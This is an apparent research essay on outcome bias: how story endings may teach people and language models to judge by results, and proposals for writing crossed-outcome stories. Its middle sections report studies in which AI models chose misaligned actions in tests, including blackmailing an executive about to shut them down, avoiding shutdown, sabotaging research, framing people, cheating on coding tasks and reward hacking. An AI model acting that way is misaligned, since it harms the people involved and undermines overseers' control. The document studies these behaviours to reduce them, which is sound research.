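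Court reports are a more mixed source. A negligence claim normally requires some damage, so nearly all of these cases involve a bad outcome. But the defendant sometimes wins because she took reasonable care, which gives a model examples of good conduct with a bad result. Hindsight still affects who wins. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote about malpractice suits, on how difficult it is to defend a radiologist who missed a tumour, because even jurors can see it once somebody has pointed it out on the X-ray. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) lists hindsight among the biases that affect judges too. Safety experts often complain of hindsight in accident reports as well, according to *Complexity in simulation-based education*, although those should be written more carefully.

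Advice forums may matter even more, because people there describe what they did and ask strangers for a verdict. They nearly always write after they know how things turned out. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models blame a narrator more when she criticises herself, and that justifying herself can backfire. Someone whose decision ended badly is more likely to describe it with regret, so the ending could affect the verdict through the tone of the post, even if the model gave no weight to the ending itself.

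Models can also pick up human habits that have little to do with plots. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) attributes some of their errors about gambles to imitating people. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models share people's tendency to blame driverless cars.

Human raters could add outcome bias during chat fine-tuning. Suppose a rater compares two answers about a physician whose patient has died, one calling the physician's decision sound and the other reckless. A rater with the usual bias will choose the harsher answer somewhat more often than she would have if the patient had lived. Over thousands of comparisons, training could turn that small difference into a consistent habit. This would fit what Raimondi and colleagues found, which was that the effect was small in base models and strong after tuning.

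Reinforcement learning that scores only the result is another possible source of outcome bias. A model that guesses the right answer to a maths problem gets the same reward as if it had worked the answer out. Training still favours sound methods, because over many problems they succeed more often than guesses. The model learns which methods work, and not necessarily how to judge somebody else's decision. But a model that learned to treat a correct answer as proof of good reasoning would make the grading error described above.

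Comparing base and tuned models can't fully separate these causes. Raimondi and colleagues suspect that the Knobe effect was already latent in the training text and that tuning brought it out. An outcome effect that appeared only after tuning could likewise have come from fables, newspapers or forum posts. The most direct way to find out what stories contribute is to train copies of one model on different stories and keep everything else the same.

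## What happens when language models are trained on stories

Computer scientists tried to teach machines good conduct from stories before ChatGPT. In February 2016, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented Quixote, a program that turned stories into rewards for a software agent. *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch a prescription as quickly as possible, which it could do by robbing the pharmacy. Quixote would reward the robot for waiting in line and paying, as people in stories about pharmacies do. Riedl called this a "primitive first step" towards moral reasoning.

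### Rewarding the steps of a story

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, tested Quixote on a simulated bank robbery. They had 60 short stories by online workers about how John robs a bank where Sally is the teller. The system turned these into rewards in five steps:

1. It grouped sentences with similar meanings into events and worked out the orders in which the events could happen.
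2. It matched the events to the 97 actions available in the simulation and dropped any event that matched nothing.
3. It arranged the remaining plots as a branching tree, in which each path was one version of the robbery.
4. It gave the agent up to 2 points for an action that moved it along a path, depending on how close the match was, and took away 1 point for any other action.
5. The agent learned by trial and error which actions earned the most points.

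An agent that earns points for the events in a story's plot has little chance to learn to judge actions by their results. In one story, the police catch John and a court convicts him, but the arrest earns points just as the other events do.

Harrison and Riedl also tried rewarding only the ending. When the agent earned points for reaching any ending, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he had taken any money. When it earned points only if John got away with the money, he walked in, emptied the till and left without dealing with Sally. Neither sequence matched anything the storytellers had described. When the agent was given Quixote's rewards, with events matched to actions by hand, it acted out one of the plots from start to finish.

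Quixote's weakness is that it treats whatever usually happens in a story as the right thing to do. Georgia Tech says the system learns that it will be rewarded for acting like the protagonist, but the protagonist here is a bank robber. Riedl told Science Friday that the stories were still "really kind of procedures", such as how to catch a plane, so they hardly have endings that could mislead anyone.

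Later projects also rewarded conduct rather than endings. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) uses *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic about a rude boy and a polite one, whose names are enough to show readers which boy to copy. In *Story Shaping* (2023), an agent rewards itself for visiting the places and performing the actions in a story, so it learns how to do a task as well as how to finish it.

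### Consequences that give away the answer

If things nearly always end well for the good characters in a set of stories, a program should be better at recognising good conduct when it can also see the ending. Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) ran almost exactly this test in *Moral Stories*. They collected 12,000 very short stories from 130 online workers, nearly all in the United States. Each story has seven sentences, which give a norm, a situation, what the main character wants, a moral and an immoral way of getting it, and the consequence of each. In one story, Ashley is HIV positive and wants her relationship to last. If she tells her partner, the partner stays with her, but if she hides it, the partner eventually finds out and feels betrayed.

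The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model often used to classify text, to classify an action as the moral or the immoral one. They varied how much of the story they gave it, and tested it on three sets of stories chosen to be difficult in different ways. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| What the model read | Unfamiliar norms | Few telltale words | Moral and immoral actions worded alike |
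|---|---|---|---|
| The action | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| The action and the norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| The action, norm, situation and intention | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Adding the consequence cut the model's error rate on unfamiliar norms from 7 to 1 per cent. Given only the action and its consequence, the model was still 98 to 99 per cent accurate. So the consequence helped the model more than the norm, the situation and the intention combined.

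Emelin and colleagues think this happened because the workers gave moral actions pleasant consequences and immoral actions unpleasant ones. The model could then succeed by detecting whether the consequence sounded happy. They add that the pattern emerged naturally and is arguably mostly true to life. But their instructions may have encouraged it. They told the workers to write the most likely consequences and to make each one reflect whether the action followed the norm. A worker could easily take this to mean that good conduct should turn out well.

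The consequences also sometimes repeat what the character did. Ashley's partner feels betrayed "by her keeping such a secret", which would give the model information about her conduct even if it made no use of the partner's feelings. Swapping the consequences and checking whether the model's verdict changes would separate these explanations. The researchers did swap consequences, but to train another classifier to recognise implausible ones. They made the implausible examples by giving each action the consequence of its opposite. Most of those pairs don't fit together, but a model trained on them also learns to classify a good act with a bad result as implausible, which is close to learning a just-world belief.

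A few of the stories break the pattern. In one, a police interrogator treats a terrorism suspect with respect, and the suspect refuses to talk. In another, James takes his sick puppy to the vet, who says it needs surgery right away. When trained models wrote their own consequences for that visit, one wrote that the puppy felt better afterwards. Human judges found 85 per cent of one model's consequences for moral actions plausible, but only 68 per cent of those for immoral ones. Emelin and colleagues suspect that language models are biased towards good conduct because most people in their training text follow the rules.

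These results support the first two steps of the argument about endings, at least for stories like these. The workers' endings closely matched the characters' conduct, and a model could use them to tell good conduct from bad, though it was already right more than nine times in ten without them. We still don't know how the model would classify the conduct of a careful person who has bad luck.

### How models end their own stories

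Developers usually have a language model write the training stories, so it matters how models tend to end them. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, collected 819 plot summaries of lesser-known films. They changed the names and asked GPT-4 to write a new summary from each film's title, genre and opening situation. People with a background in English or story analysis then labelled 440 of the summaries by how the main character's fortunes rose and fell.

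| Shape of the plot | Human writers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A gradual fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| A fall, a rise and a final fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| A gradual rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The two falling plots made up nearly a quarter of the human summaries and 3 per cent of GPT-4's. In more than half of GPT-4's plots, the character gets into trouble and then out of it, which was also the most common plot in the human summaries. Tian and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have pushed the model towards a positive tone. They didn't test this, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

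Research on other models also supports this, though less directly. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) finds that relationships between science fiction characters are friendlier in stories by models than in stories by people. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) describes stories that GPT-4o mini wrote for many countries. The plots were very similar, and the hero usually resolved the conflict by organising the community.

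Tian and colleagues recorded the characters' fortunes but not their behavior, so their data can't distinguish a just ending from a merely happy one. A cheerful story about a successful thief would count as a gradual rise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a fault much closer to outcome bias. Developers can train a model to write fiction by using a second model to score its stories, but the writing model may learn tricks that raise its scores without improving the stories. The paper lists penalties introduced at different points in training to discourage such tricks. One applies to stories in which a character feels guilty about a harmful act until somebody explains that it secretly saved many more lives. The paper's stated objection to this "tidy vindication" is that it removes the conflict from the story.

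The twist also relies on bad moral reasoning, because the character didn't know about the other lives when she acted. It is the opposite of the careful captain's story, since an unforeseen good result clears someone who may have acted badly. A learner that often met this plot could learn to treat guilt as a misunderstanding that the ending will correct.

Readers may also prefer tidy plots. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* describes a 2026 experiment that trained a model to follow the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov's account of plot, in which a story begins in balance, loses it and finds a new balance. Readers tended to prefer stories that included these stages. The new balance could be sad, but it still leaves the situation settled.

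### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Three research teams have recently trained models on invented texts about AIs and then tested how the models behave. In the largest experiment, Tice and colleagues tested whether a model comes to act like the AIs described in its training text. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The first used ordinary web text, and the second used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary text with about 1 per cent invented documents mixed in, which showed AIs behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

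In the tests, the model was told it was an AI and had to choose between two actions. One was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers wanted, and would help the AI gain power or avoid being shut down. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| What the model read | Scenarios the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
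| Ordinary text without AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

For each of 2,671 test scenarios, Tice and colleagues generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation made the good choice. The model improved just as much on 1,503 scenarios for which they had generated no documents, so it had learned more than specific answers. Part of the effect remained after chat fine-tuning. When the researchers then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text.

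However, much of this material was nonfiction, such as research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters. It also included science fiction and film plots. Tice and colleagues tried two all-fiction sets of texts as well. One contained 5,219 out-of-copyright works with a kindly AI added, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The other contained 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character, set in many times and places. Both did much worse than the mixed documents, and the researchers call the results negative.

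They suggest that the mixed documents worked better because they resembled the tests and were almost entirely about the AI's choice. Most of a novel is scenery, plot and other people, and the AI often wasn't the main character. The fall from 45 to 9 per cent therefore shows that training on text about AIs can change a model's choices, but it is weak evidence that training on stories can do so.

### Stories in Claude's training

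Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more success with fiction when they tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in tests. In one test, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Older Claude models often tried to blackmail him. The researchers think the models treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs usually do in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

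The researchers therefore trained a base model on different stories. In a small experiment, training on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution reduced misconduct compared with a model that had skipped the stories. The researchers then added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to a larger collection of documents about the constitution. This reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test, compared with training on the documents alone. With a large set of documents and an emphasis on positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

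None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described only a difficult conversation with a user. The narration gave the AI's reasons and showed it staying calm, setting limits and dealing with self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues thought these psychological skills mattered but acknowledged that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

The endings could matter too. The prompt that the researchers published for the early stories includes the constitution, a title and a length, and specifies an AI that embodies the constitution. It doesn't specify an ending, so that was left to the model writing the story. This was a base model, so human feedback may not have influenced its endings.

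### OpenAI's attempt to repeat the result

OpenAI tested whether the documents from Tice and colleagues would work on a stronger model. It took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on 230,000 documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither set. All three copies then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. They received no safety training because it might have hidden the effect of the documents.

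On the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues used, the models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On seven tests of chat responses, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents mostly had similar results. The first did better on a blackmail test, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests of agent behavior, including checks for secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models didn't differ reliably on average.

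OpenAI's post quotes the summary of one of the positive documents, a film plot called "The Watcher Within". An AI that checks another AI's code chooses truth over deception, and the plot shows that "a protected system remains safe only when honesty guides every action". This is a just-world plot. A model could learn from it that a monitor should be honest, that honesty keeps systems safe, or that a monitor should be honest because it keeps systems safe. The last is a poor lesson because an AI that learned it might lie when a lie seemed harmless. One sample doesn't show how common such plots were among the 230,000 documents.

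### Why the results differ

The experiments' results are more alike than their headlines suggest. OpenAI found the same effect as Tice and colleagues on the same questions and, like Anthropic, found less blackmail after training on the good documents. The results differ mainly in how far the effect spreads to situations unlike those in the documents.

Fiction may have worked for Anthropic because the company used more capable models, narrated the AI's reasons, and combined the stories with documents describing the same character. Its models were also later trained to be Claude, whereas OpenAI's had no safety training to build on. The amount of text doesn't explain the result, since Tice and colleagues' rewritten novels came to 880 million tokens, nearly thirty times as much as Anthropic's 12,000 stories. But the teams differed in so many other ways that nobody can say which difference mattered.

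Training on documents about badly behaved AIs did not consistently make models worse, as it would have if models simply copied the characters in their training text. In OpenAI's chat tests, the documents did no harm and sometimes helped. Tice and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, a model trained on such documents throughout chose the misaligned action 21 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for a model trained only on ordinary text. When the documents came only near the end of training, the figure was over 42 per cent.

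OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may draw a model's attention to the subject, so that it learns good conduct more quickly later. Another possible explanation is that stories about rogue AIs are often cautionary tales, and a model might learn from the disaster at the end not to behave that way. It would then be learning from outcomes, although the lesson would be a good one. This is only a guess, because none of the three teams reported how its stories ended.

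All three experiments measured what a model does, or says it would do, when it has a chance to misbehave, but not how it judges someone else whose good decision turned out badly. A model could become much less likely to blackmail anyone and still blame the physician for his patient's death. Conduct can also change without any influence from a story's ending, as *Story Imprinting* showed.

### An experiment that changes only the ending

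No published experiment seems to have changed only the endings of a set of training stories while keeping the characters' conduct the same. Such an experiment would need three versions of the same stories, identical up to the outcome, with half the characters acting well and half badly. In the matched set, good conduct would end well and bad conduct would end badly. The reversed set would switch these outcomes, and in the crossed set, good and bad conduct would each end well half the time. Training another copy of the model on the stories without their endings would show what it learns from the conduct alone.

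The stories should also identify which characters acted well, because otherwise a model would have to rely on its earlier training. A narrator could judge the conduct correctly in a closing remark, whatever the result. The model could then predict the remark from either the conduct or the ending in the matched set, but only from the conduct in the crossed set.

After training, each copy would take three kinds of test:

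- **Verdicts.** The model rates people such as the physician and the ferry captain, with everything they knew included in the question and only the result varied.
- **Expectations.** The model estimates how likely it is that a nurse who reports a fraud will lose her job, or that a captain who skips a check will arrive safely.
- **Conduct.** The model works alone on a task and discovers its own mistake. In some versions admitting the mistake costs it nothing, and in others it means failing the task when nobody would otherwise have found out.

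Each idea about what endings teach predicts a different pattern.

| What endings teach | After matched stories | After crossed stories | After reversed stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same results as the other sets | Same results as the other sets | Same results as the other sets |
| To judge people by results | A larger outcome effect | A smaller outcome effect | The smallest effect, or more blame after good results |
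| To expect good conduct to pay | Too much confidence that honesty will be rewarded | Little difference between the prospects of honest and dishonest people | Too much confidence that honesty will be punished |
| To act well for the reward | Good conduct until honesty has a cost | No reward to act for, so a cost matters less | Worse conduct even when honesty is free |

The results may not all support the same row, since a model could learn one of these lessons without the others. Training on the crossed stories could also do harm, because a model that learned to treat care and results as unconnected would give bad advice about ferry safety.

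Repeating the whole comparison without the narrator's remarks would be useful. If a model judges conduct by the ending itself, training on the reversed stories should then lead it to approve of carelessness. If it still condemns carelessness, what it had already learned about right and wrong has a stronger effect than the plots.

The experiment wouldn't require training a model from scratch. Tice and colleagues got a large effect by taking a model already trained on 550 billion tokens and ending its training with a billion more, half of them from invented documents. The main expense would be repeating the training, because two copies trained on the same stories can differ by chance. Suppose the outcome effect on the bypass case is 1.0 point after matched stories and 0.8 after crossed ones, and that identical training runs typically differ from their average by 0.1. With one run of each, the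 difference of 0.2 is 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. With five runs of each, it is more than three times its standard error.

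## Writing and choosing stories that separate conduct from result

Parents, teachers and developers can choose stories more carefully without waiting for that experiment. They can include stories in which careful people are unlucky, make a character's reasons clear before the ending, or ask the learner to explain what happened. There is some evidence for each approach, though none of it comes from varying only the endings.

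### The ferry case in four versions

In a set of crossed stories, a reader can't use the ending to tell who acted well. Here is the ferry case written that way. All four versions have the same opening:

> The last ferry was late, and forty people sat aboard in the cold. The forecast was calm. Captain Reid still had to go below and make sure the hatches near the waterline were shut, which would take ten minutes. She knew an open hatch could sink the boat.

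1. She went below, found a loose hatch and shut it. The crossing was uneventful, and by nine everyone was ashore. Reid had been right to look. She couldn't know which night it would matter, and forty people were relying on her.
2. She went below, found a loose hatch and shut it. An hour out, the hull struck a drifting container that nobody could have seen in the dark, and eleven people drowned. Reid wrote to every family. She had been right to look. She couldn't know which night it would matter, and forty people were relying on her.
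3. She cast off without looking. A hatch was loose, but the sea stayed flat, and by nine everyone was ashore. Reid had been wrong not to look. She couldn't know which night it would matter, and forty people were relying on her.
4. She cast off without looking. A hatch was loose, a swell got up that no forecast had mentioned, and eleven people drowned. Reid wrote to every family. She had been wrong not to look. She couldn't know which night it would matter, and forty people were relying on her.

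The narrator's verdict comes last, as in the proposed experiment, and depends only on Reid's conduct. The narrator judges only her decision, so the stories don't take a side on whether she deserves more punishment in the fourth version than in the third.

Psychologists already write stories this way, though to measure moral judgment rather than teach it. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018) used 64 everyday situations, each in four versions, in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*. In one situation, Steve puts a box of tins on a high shelf while Nathan works just below. The versions vary whether Steve believes the shelf will hold or break, and whether it actually holds or breaks.

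An experiment about an imaginary shipping trade provides the best evidence that a few such stories could change what a model learns. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about clerks who assign trading runs to crews by following a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had little work. They then gave the model 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable one. In tests where the charter's choice was not the most profitable, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2 per cent) replaced by ones in which the clerk chose profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

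Just-world stories are like the original 8,192 examples, because in both, judging by conduct and judging by results always give the same answer. If learners respond to stories as the model responded to its examples, a few stories about careful people who are unlucky might be enough to teach them to judge by conduct. But a few stories in which the narrator blames an unlucky captain could do just as much harm. When Baines and colleagues made a tenth of the examples favour one motive and another tenth favour the other, both motives weakened. The narrator's verdicts therefore need to be consistent. However, the experiment involved choosing crews rather than judging people, and the researchers trained most versions of the model only once.

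Another result from the same paper suggests that just telling the learner not to judge by results, though easier than using stories, would work less well. When the documents described two of the charter's rules without showing a clerk applying them, the model followed those rules less often.

However, crossed stories may be less enjoyable, and a child may well prefer "The Three Little Pigs". Audiences like to see good characters rewarded, and a reader who has heard about the loose hatch in the third version will expect it to have consequences.

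### Giving the reasons before the ending

In all four versions, readers learn what Reid knows about open hatches before they learn what happens to the ferry. This should help them judge her decision by what she knew, much as hearing an expert's estimate of the risk made people less harsh on an unlucky farmer.

Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt, in *The Development of Intention-Based Morality*, tested something similar with children aged four to eight and with adults. In one story, Sally tries to stroke her pet, but it jumps up and she hits it by accident. In another, Anne tries to hit her pet, but it wriggles and she strokes it instead. In an earlier study using the same stories, participants gave characters like Anne only 0.33 points more punishment than characters like Sally, on a scale from 0 to 2. When the researchers asked about the character's intention just before the judgment, and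 corrected wrong answers, the gap grew to 0.58. It was 0.78 when the story also explained how the character had been careful, although this further increase could be due to chance. Neither change made a detectable difference to ratings of how good or bad the character was.

Telling children that someone was careful often didn't convince them. In about a third of their answers, four- to six-year-olds called the character careless, although they had just heard otherwise. A writer should therefore show Reid's hand on the hatch, and perhaps mention it again after the sinking.

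Children may also punish by results because they think the adults in the story don't know what the character intended. In the second experiment, participants gave 85 answers about punishment that followed the result rather than the intention. The researchers then asked what the parents should do if they learned what the character had intended, and 65 of the answers changed. The question may just have reminded participants of the intention, but it would still be sensible to let the inspector who questions Reid know that she made the check.

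The order of events matters less for adults. Leloup and colleagues had 37 students assign between 0 and 6 punishment tokens after reading the intention first or the outcome first. Whichever they read last counted slightly more, but the order changed the average punishment by less than 0.2 tokens. The average changed by 2.9 tokens depending on whether the character meant harm, and by 1.15 tokens depending on whether anyone got hurt.

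Very young children may need a different approach. *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation* describes a study in which three-year-olds tended to judge by the first bad thing they heard, whether it was an intention or an outcome. The only bad thing in the story of the careful captain is the sinking, so telling the story in a different order wouldn't change how they judge her. A direct warning may work with slightly older children. Nobes and colleagues report in *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* that children aged five to eight judged mainly by intention, as adults do, after training that included advice to "not focus too much" on consequences.

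A character's reasons can also mislead a reader, because careless people have reasons too. Reid might skip the check because the forecast is calm and her passengers are cold. If every character who explains her thinking turns out to be right, a learner may start to trust anyone with a fluent excuse. Stories therefore need some characters who reason badly, and a narrator or another character who notices their mistakes.

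### Asking the learner to explain

Walker and Lombrozo (2017), in *Explaining the moral of the story*, tested whether children learn more from a story when they have to explain parts of it. They read picture books to five- and six-year-olds, stopping halfway through and again at the end to ask a question. In one book, townspeople laugh at a boy called Jocko because he is different, but later play with him. Some children had to explain why the townspeople decided to play with Jocko, while others only had to confirm that they did. The children got no feedback on their answers.

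In the first study, of 48 children, those who explained scored 2.7 out of 4 on tests of whether they had understood the lesson, compared with 1.8 for those who confirmed events. The second study, of 96 children, added a group who were simply told the lesson, and a practical problem. After a story about families who combine their paints, for example, the experimenter said that she and her brother had a dollar each and wanted to buy their mother flowers, and that the big bunch cost two dollars.

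| What the children did during the story | Average score out of 5 | Stated the lesson themselves | Applied it to the practical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained events | 3.6 | 41% | 84% |
| Heard the lesson from the experimenter | 3.0 | 34% | 72% |
| Confirmed events | 2.9 | 13% | 63% |

The children who explained had reliably higher average scores than both other groups, but on each of the two tests in the table they reliably beat only the children who confirmed events. They also did best on a harder test, matching Jocko's story with one about a girl who walks on her hands rather than with another story about Jocko that had a different lesson. They didn't remember the stories any better. Only 9 per cent of them mentioned the lesson in their explanation at the end, so the benefit can't have come mainly from saying it aloud.

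Explaining seems to help children find whatever lesson a story contains, including a misleading one. Each of these stories ended by confirming its moral. In one, whose moral is "good things come to those who wait", Mr Muffet plants apple seeds, waits patiently and gets his tree. The experimenter asked the children why he was happy at the end. Answering that question well gives a child practice in connecting good conduct with a reward.

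Explaining could also make children overlook exceptions. Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues, in *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood*, found that five-year-olds who explained what they saw tended to favour ideas that covered more cases and ideas that fitted what they already believed. A child who knows fifty stories about careless people coming to harm might explain why the careful captain's ferry sank by deciding that she must have missed a hatch. Asking why Reid went below, or whether she should do the same tomorrow, would probably be safer than asking why the ferry sank.

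### Training a model on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether it helps to give a language model reasons as well as examples of good conduct. They tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22 per cent of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers with extra instructions, such as to be honest and to object openly to unjust rules, and removed the instructions before training. These answers contained more reasoning about ethics and values, and training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

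In another set of conversations, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1 per cent, matching the result from a set of temptation examples 28 times as large. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader test of its behaviour.

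The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no training.

These results support teaching reasons, although the extra instructions may have changed other things about the answers besides the amount of reasoning. They don't show what effect endings have, because the researchers never varied how the choices turned out. But advice has an advantage over most stories, because the adviser speaks before anyone has acted and there is no result to judge by.

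Besides reasons, rewarding good traits may also help. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing good traits in realistic situations, and the models' behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered.

Model Spec Midtraining, a method published in 2026, uses documents to link a model's expected behaviour to the values behind it before the model learns from examples. Baines and colleagues repeated the work on six models. In one experiment, the documents linked liking cream cheese to either affordability or America, and later examples taught only the liking. If the method works, the examples should strengthen whichever value the documents supplied. This clearly happened in six of the twelve comparisons, while one was borderline and five showed no reliable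 effect.

In a second experiment, explanations gave a model some protection against bad examples. When 2 per cent of the examples went against the intended values, misconduct rose from 6 to 31 per cent in a model that had read the explanations, and reached 65 per cent in one that hadn't.

A model can also give the right reasons without acting on them. In the shipping experiment, the model that had switched to profit still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning, often considered the charter in its reasoning and sometimes quoted it word for word, but then chose the most profitable crew. So asking a learner to recite the moral is a poor test of whether a story has worked.

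### How often careful captains should sink

Someone worried about just-world plots could overcorrect by choosing stories in which virtue always loses. The ending would then be just as reliable a clue to who behaved well, and readers could start treating failure as a sign of integrity. They could also come to expect that honesty is punished. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether such stories make people cynical. But in several of the experiments with children, hearing a story in which someone was praised for honesty made the children more honest, and a collection without such stories might lose that benefit.

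Stories that ignore results could teach indifference to harm. If eleven people drown and the narrator says only that Reid followed the rules, the learner may conclude that following the rules is all that matters. That is why Reid writes to the families even when she has done nothing wrong. She should also learn from what happened. After hitting the container, she might ask for a better searchlight, which wouldn't mean that her earlier decision was wrong. The third version could continue with a deckhand finding the loose hatch in harbour and reporting it. That ending would be more interesting and would show readers that a safe arrival can hide a serious mistake.

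An author could try to avoid both kinds of overcorrection by using an accurate mix of endings. Suppose the author wrote one story for each of 200,000 crossings, half of them with a careful captain, and ships sank at the earlier rates of one in 100,000 with the check and one in 1,000 without it.

| | Arrives | Sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Captain makes the check | 99,999 | 1 |
| Captain skips the check | 99,900 | 100 |

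Someone who judged these captains by results would be right 50.05 per cent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. But if a publisher found the other stories dull and printed only the 101 sinkings, the captain would be careless in all but one. Although every story would still be true to life, the collection would give readers something very close to a just-world plot.

A dozen ferry stories can't show the difference between a risk of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, and nobody can read 200,000 of them. For many moral choices, such as reporting fraud at a hospital, an author would also have to guess how often each outcome happens. It makes more sense to state the odds in the story when they are known, and to choose endings for what they teach about judging people.

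Not every story has to belong to a crossed set. In the earlier invented collection, bad conduct ended badly 80 per cent of the time and good conduct 15 per cent. If crossed stories replaced a tenth of that collection, the chance that a character who ended badly had acted badly would fall only from 84 to 81 per cent. Readers' expectations would barely change, but readers would regularly meet characters whose results didn't match their conduct. The shipping experiment gives some hope that a tenth would be enough, at least for a model.

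Accuracy matters more if learners get their expectations about the world mainly from stories, but models and children have other sources. They have fewer chances to hear someone explain that a captain was right to make the check even though her ferry sank that night.
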